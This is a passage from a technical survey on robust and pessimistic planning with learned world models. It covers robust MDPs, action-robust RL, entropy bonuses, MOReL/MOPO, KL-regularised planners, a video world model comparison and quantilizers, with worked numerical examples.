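Uniform noise does not depend on how much data supports a plan. Several other methods can account for this, but the user must supply something extra, such as a set of possible models, an estimate of the model's uncertainty or a policy worth trusting.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single learned model with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of models that the user considers possible. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

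$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V_P^{\pi}.$$

If the real environment $M$ is in the set, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ never does worse than its score. This also limits the planning loss. The real value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case score, which is at least the worst-case score of the truly best policy $\pi^*$. Therefore

$$V_M^{\pi^*} - V_M^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; V_M^{\pi^*} - \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V_P^{\pi^*}.$$

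The bound for noisy planning includes the largest value error among all the policies searched. In worst-case planning, only errors about the best policy matter, and the model can be badly wrong elsewhere as long as the uncertainty set allows for it.

The problem is not always tractable. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, explain that it can be NP-hard in general, but takes only polynomial time if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. If it is also independent for each action, value iteration works with a minimum added:

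$$V(s) = \max_a\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\right],$$

where $V(s)$ is the worst-case value of a state and $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions that the user considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$.

Rectangular sets make the planner more cautious because they allow every error to occur at once. Take the earlier choice between a ledge worth 10 after three steps that each require an exact action and a road worth 7 after six steps with any actions. Suppose one unknown step on the ledge may fail with probability 0.3. The ledge is then worth at least 7. A rectangular set must allow each of the three steps to fail with that probability, which lowers the worst-case value to $10 \times 0.7^3 \approx 3.4$.

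The size of the set matters just as much. Suppose that, for every state and action, the worst-case model can replace the predicted next state with any other state with probability $d$. The worst replacement is always the state with the lowest value. If $d$ is the same everywhere, this is the earlier case of mixing one fixed distribution into every prediction, so the plan is the same as under discount regularisation. At $d = 0.2$, the agent stays on the ledge. The method is worth using only if the set is larger where there is less data. With $d = 0.3$ on a poorly known ledge and $d = 0.02$ on a well-known road, the ledge scores 3.4 and the road scores 6.2, so the agent takes the road.

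An ensemble of separately trained neural networks can serve as the set of models. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, trained three models and a second policy that picked the worst of them for each transition. This gave better results on small control tasks than trusting the learned dynamics. An ε-greedy variant sometimes picked a model at random, which adds noise to the choice of model rather than to the action. An ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its models share.

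### An adversary that takes over the action

Action-robust planning keeps the learned model but assumes that the random actions are the worst possible ones. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions. In the probabilistic version, an adversary chooses the action with probability $\alpha$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the Bellman equation for tasks of fixed length, in which the value of a state is

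$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Worst-case planning differs from noisy planning only in using the minimum action value instead of the average. The earlier state with actions worth 10, 6, 2 and 2 is worth 8.4 at $\alpha = 0.2$, compared with 9 under uniform noise. The paper also proves that some optimal policy is deterministic, and that an agent can learn it in about as many episodes as an ordinary task requires, up to logarithmic factors.

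On the ledge, an adversary always picks a fatal action, whereas a uniformly random action is fatal three times out of four. With an adversary, the ledge scores $10(1-\alpha)^3$, and the planner switches to the road at about $\alpha = 0.11$ instead of 0.15. The gap widens if few actions are dangerous. If only one of ten actions at each step were fatal, the ledge would score at least 7.3 at any rate of uniform noise and the planner would always choose it, but with an adversary the planner would still switch at 0.11. An adversary therefore suits cases where rare bad actions are the main concern, as with a component that fails in the worst direction.

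Tessler and colleagues prove that this version is a special case of a robust MDP. The robust MDP's set of models contains every softened model that draws the replacement actions from some policy, and noisy planning uses one of them. But the adversary can only choose among the agent's own actions, so it cannot expose an error that affects all of them. On the earlier false road, where the model predicts a reward of 9 for any actions and the real reward is 1, the adversary leaves the score at 9. The planner switches from the ledge to this road once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.035.

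In the noisy-action version, which is for continuous actions, the adversary always interferes, but only a little. If the agent intends $a$ and the adversary picks $\bar a$, the executed action is $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. With actions between −2 and 2 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary can move the executed action anywhere within an interval 0.2 wide. A planner that aims at a fixed point therefore gains nothing from a reward peak only 0.1 wide, but can still get the full reward from a peak 1 wide. The best policy may need to be random, because the adversary chooses its action without seeing the agent's.

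Tessler and colleagues relate the probabilistic version to sudden pushes, and the noisy-action version to a constant force such as extra weight on a robot. In simulated robot tasks, their agents often did better even without disturbances. The agents had no learned transition model, so the gain may come from an easier search, as it may for the one-legged robot described earlier.

### Entropy bonuses as robust planning

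Some researchers argue that an entropy bonus already amounts to robust planning. This is true for errors in the rewards, but much less so for errors in the transitions.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the reward plus the entropy bonus equals the worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions. For a single decision with a bonus of size η, and up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy, the set contains every reward function $\tilde r$ with

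$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\eta} \le 1.$$

In their example, two actions are worth 2 and 1, and η = 1. The best policy under the bonus takes the first action 73 percent of the time. In its worst case in the set, both actions have a reward of 1.62, so its guaranteed reward is 1.62. A policy that always takes the first action can end up with only 1.31. This theorem assumes that the transitions are right.

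For transitions, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound, and it requires training on a different reward. Let $J(\pi; p, r)$ be the total reward plus entropy that policy π collects in $T$ steps under transitions $p$. With discrete actions, the bound should read

$$\min_{\tilde p} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \;\ge\; \exp\!\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r) + \ln T - \epsilon\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(s' \mid s,a),$$

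where $\mathcal{H}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the entropy of the next state and $\epsilon$ limits how far the transitions $\tilde p$ may depart from $p$. The published version leaves out the $-\epsilon$ and fails in a one-step task with two actions that both earn 1. The left side is then $1 + \ln 2 = 1.69$ and the right side is 2. Including the term doesn't change which policy maximises the bound for a given $\epsilon$.

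This is a weak guarantee for planning in a learned model. All rewards must be positive, which excludes tasks that give reward only at the end, like the ledge. The substitute reward depends on how random the real transitions are, which the agent may not know. The bound can also be extremely low when a task needs exact actions. With four actions and deterministic transitions, $\epsilon$ must be at least $T\ln 4$ just to include the learned model. The entropy of a policy that chooses at random offsets that amount, but a nearly deterministic policy has too little entropy to do so, and over ten steps its bound is about a million times lower.

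Derman and colleagues reach a sharper result. They prove that penalising the policy alone is equivalent to planning against reward errors, with the transitions taken as known. If the errors in each state lie in a ball of radius $\alpha_r$, the penalty is $\alpha_r\lVert\pi_s\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. With four actions, it is 1 for a fixed choice and 0.5 for a uniform one. Transition errors in a ball of radius $\alpha_P$ add a second penalty,

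$$\alpha_P\,\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert,$$

which depends on the values $v$ of all the states. An ordinary entropy bonus contains no such term, since it doesn't depend on how much the agent stands to lose by ending up in the wrong state.

Adding both penalties makes robust planning fast. On a five-by-five grid, ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds and planning with the penalties took 0.03, while a robust planner that solved a minimisation problem at every step took about 100 seconds. However, the convergence proof holds only for tiny transition errors. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with 100 states, $\alpha_P$ must be below about 0.001. It also can't exceed the smallest transition probability from the state, which is zero for most models based on counts.

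A related theorem in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any reward-robust problem, there is a reward function with which entropy-regularised learning solves it. But constructing that reward function requires already having the robust solution.

The experiments are more encouraging than the transition theorem. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to insert a peg and then moved the hole in the worst direction. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the agent with an entropy bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal. When they changed the masses of simulated robots after training, agents with a large bonus did at least as well as Tessler and colleagues' action-robust agents. Knowing several routes to the goal helps when the environment changes, as in these tests, but knowing several routes to a false reward doesn't stop a planner from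 exploiting it.

### Pessimistic planning

Pessimistic planning lowers a plan's score where the data behind the model are thin. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, do this with a hard boundary:

1. Fit a model to the recorded data.
2. Mark each state-action pair as known if the total-variation error of its predicted transitions is guaranteed to be at most some limit $d$, and as unknown otherwise.
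3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to a halt state, where the agent receives a large negative reward forever.
4. Plan in the changed model.

This handles the false road if the agent has never seen the road's end and the detector marks that part as unknown. The planner then predicts a penalty there instead of 9 and keeps the agent on the ledge.

If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the starting states are known and the planner solves the changed model exactly, the loss is at most

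$$\frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the second term is 73 if that happens after 100 steps and 10 if it happens after 300, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 200. More data of the same kind shrink the first term but may never remove the second, because a policy that the data never show can't be judged safe. The first term alone exceeds 200 once $d$ is above about 0.005, so the bound is no help in setting the limit.

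Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gradual penalty instead. The planner receives the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action. Their proof starts from an exact formula. A policy's predicted value exceeds its real value by the sum, along its path in the model, of the discounted errors in the expected value of the next state. If $u$ bounds the total-variation error and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, each of those errors is at most $uR/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes the penalised score a lower bound on the real value. The loss is then at most $2\lambda$ times the total discounted uncertainty along the best policy's path in the model.

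At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, this $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 incurs a penalty about as large as the maximum reward for one step. Users normally tune $\lambda$ to a smaller value, which gives up the guarantee. A gradual penalty lets a plan cross one uncertain step if the gain is large enough, whereas MOReL's halt state ends the plan there.

Both methods depend on how well they detect uncertainty. MOPO's theory requires $u$ to exceed the true error everywhere, but the practical version uses the spread predicted by the networks, which isn't guaranteed to do so. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data contain it. But the approach has moved beyond benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style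 penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

Pessimism can also be too restrictive. *SAFER* describes this dilemma in autonomous driving. A planner that stays within its data can hardly drive better than the recorded drivers, but one that goes beyond the data tends to choose manoeuvres that its model overrates.

### Planners tied to the data policy

Estimating which actions the data contain is often easier than estimating how wrong the model is. Let $\pi_b$ be the data policy, meaning the policy that collected the data, and let $\hat u(x,a)$ be the model's predicted utility for action $a$ in situation $x$. A common rule is

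$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a \mid x)\,e^{\hat u(x,a)/\beta}.$$

The rule maximises the predicted utility minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data policy $\pi_b$, $\sum_a \pi(a)\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_b(a))$. As β approaches zero, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted utility among those the data policy ever takes. With a very large β, it copies the data policy. If $\pi_b$ is uniform, the rule reduces to the entropy bonus.

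In the earlier example, the usual action was tried 97 times and three equally good others were tried once each. If the estimate for the usual action is 0.5, and one rare action succeeded while the other two failed, greedy planning and noisy planning both choose the lucky action. The rule above chooses it 11 percent of the time with β = 0.2 and 60 percent of the time with β = 0.1, so β needs tuning just as the noise rate does.

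The reward theorem explains why this helps. With the data policy in place of the uniform one, the rule plans against utilities $u$ for which the average of $e^{(\hat u - u)/\beta}$ under $\pi_b$ is at most 1. It therefore guards against the model overrating an action that makes up 1 percent of the data by up to 4.6β, but one that makes up 97 percent by only 0.03β. When the agent makes a single decision and the model predicts everything that follows, a transition error is an error in the predicted utility, so the same protection applies.

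The search can also stay near the data. The planner in *Back on Track* varies the existing policy's action only in directions that are common in recorded actions. In one setting, 13 directions replaced 60 separate action values. The planner takes over only when a monitor detects that the policy has stopped making progress. Across ten simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. That gain comes from the whole system, not just the restricted search. The paper reports that restricting the search reduces model exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

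### A comparison on video world models

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these decision rules. The world model generates a video predicting what will happen after an action, and the planner picks one action for the whole video. The tasks included kicking a ball in a gust of wind and pushing blocks with a robot arm. The policy that collected the training data deviated from its default action in 0.5, 5 or 25 percent of clips. These settings are called low, partial and high support.

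The table shows average regret, which is the utility lost relative to the best action, scaled so that a random action scores 1. All the low-support figures include 300 extra clips that Kim and colleagues collected where the data were missing.

| Decision rule | Low | Partial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised (the rule above) | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
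| Worst of several generated videos | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the spread | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound based on counts | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.152 |
| SPIBB (departs from the data policy only where data suffice) | 0.656 | 0.573 | 0.487 |
| BCQ (only actions typical of the data) | 0.909 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| Data policy | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.985 |

The KL-regularised planner performs almost the same as the ten-model lower bound but needs only one model. The pessimistic rules that use one model do slightly worse. The two rules that stay closest to the data do much worse, because staying close to the data makes sense only if the data show good behaviour, and the data policy here is barely better than acting at random.

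Kim and colleagues also tested greedy planning, but their main results table doesn't list it separately, so it is unclear how much either kind of caution improved the results. A greedy row would also have shown the result of planning with ε-greedy noise, because that noise cannot change the plan when there is only one decision.

Two other results suggest that the choice of rule matters less than the data. Without the 300 extra clips, the KL-regularised planner's regret at low support was 0.693. In one task, a wider search helped only where the model had enough data to rank the extra candidates. Scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 lowered the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30 at partial support, but at low support regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

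### Quantilizers

Unlike the KL-regularised rule, a quantilizer has a fixed limit on how much more often it takes an action than the data policy does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which Jessica Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. Taylor was concerned with agents whose utility function leaves out something their operators care about, but the method applies equally when the utility is wrong because the model is inaccurate.

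A quantilizer ranks the plans from a trusted distribution by predicted utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. For example, with $q = 0.05$ it could draw 1,000 plans from the trusted policy and execute a random one of the best 50. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So for any cost that is never negative,

$$\text{expected cost of the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of the trusted distribution}.$$

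The cost can be the amount by which the model overrates a plan, counted as zero if it underrates it. If this cost averages 0.2 over trusted plans, it averages at most 4 over the quantilizer's choices at $q = 0.05$. This bound holds even if the user doesn't know which plans the model overrates. In the example with one lucky rare action, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes that action 10 percent of the time and the usual action otherwise.

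The bound is useful only if harmful plans are rare under the trusted distribution. Lowering $q$ gives better plans but weaker protection, and as $q$ approaches zero the method becomes ordinary maximisation over the trusted plans. The protection also depends on whether the quantilizer ranks whole plans or individual decisions. At $q = 0.5$, ranking whole plans makes any plan at most twice as likely as under the trusted distribution, whereas quantilizing each of ten decisions separately can make a sequence of actions $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely.

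### What the user has to supply

| Method | What it needs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP | A set of models that contains the real one | The user can say how wrong each prediction might be, and failure is costly |
| Action-robust planning | The rate of adversarial actions | Actions may really fail, and a few of them are dangerous |
| Pessimistic planning | An uncertainty estimate that is reliable away from the data | The data are uneven but cover at least one good policy |
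| KL-regularised planning | An estimate of the data policy, and β | The data policy is decent and tries some alternatives |
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution over plans, and $q$ | A limit on harm matters more than the best result |

Suppose an agent has crossed the ledge 400 times and never reached the end of the road. Planning with uniform noise of 0.2 still makes it choose the road. A pessimistic planner keeps the agent on the ledge if the estimated uncertainty is high at the end of the road, and a planner tied to the data does so if the policy that collected the data almost always took the ledge. But a network's uncertainty estimate can be low for places missing from its training data, and then the pessimistic planner may choose the road as well.
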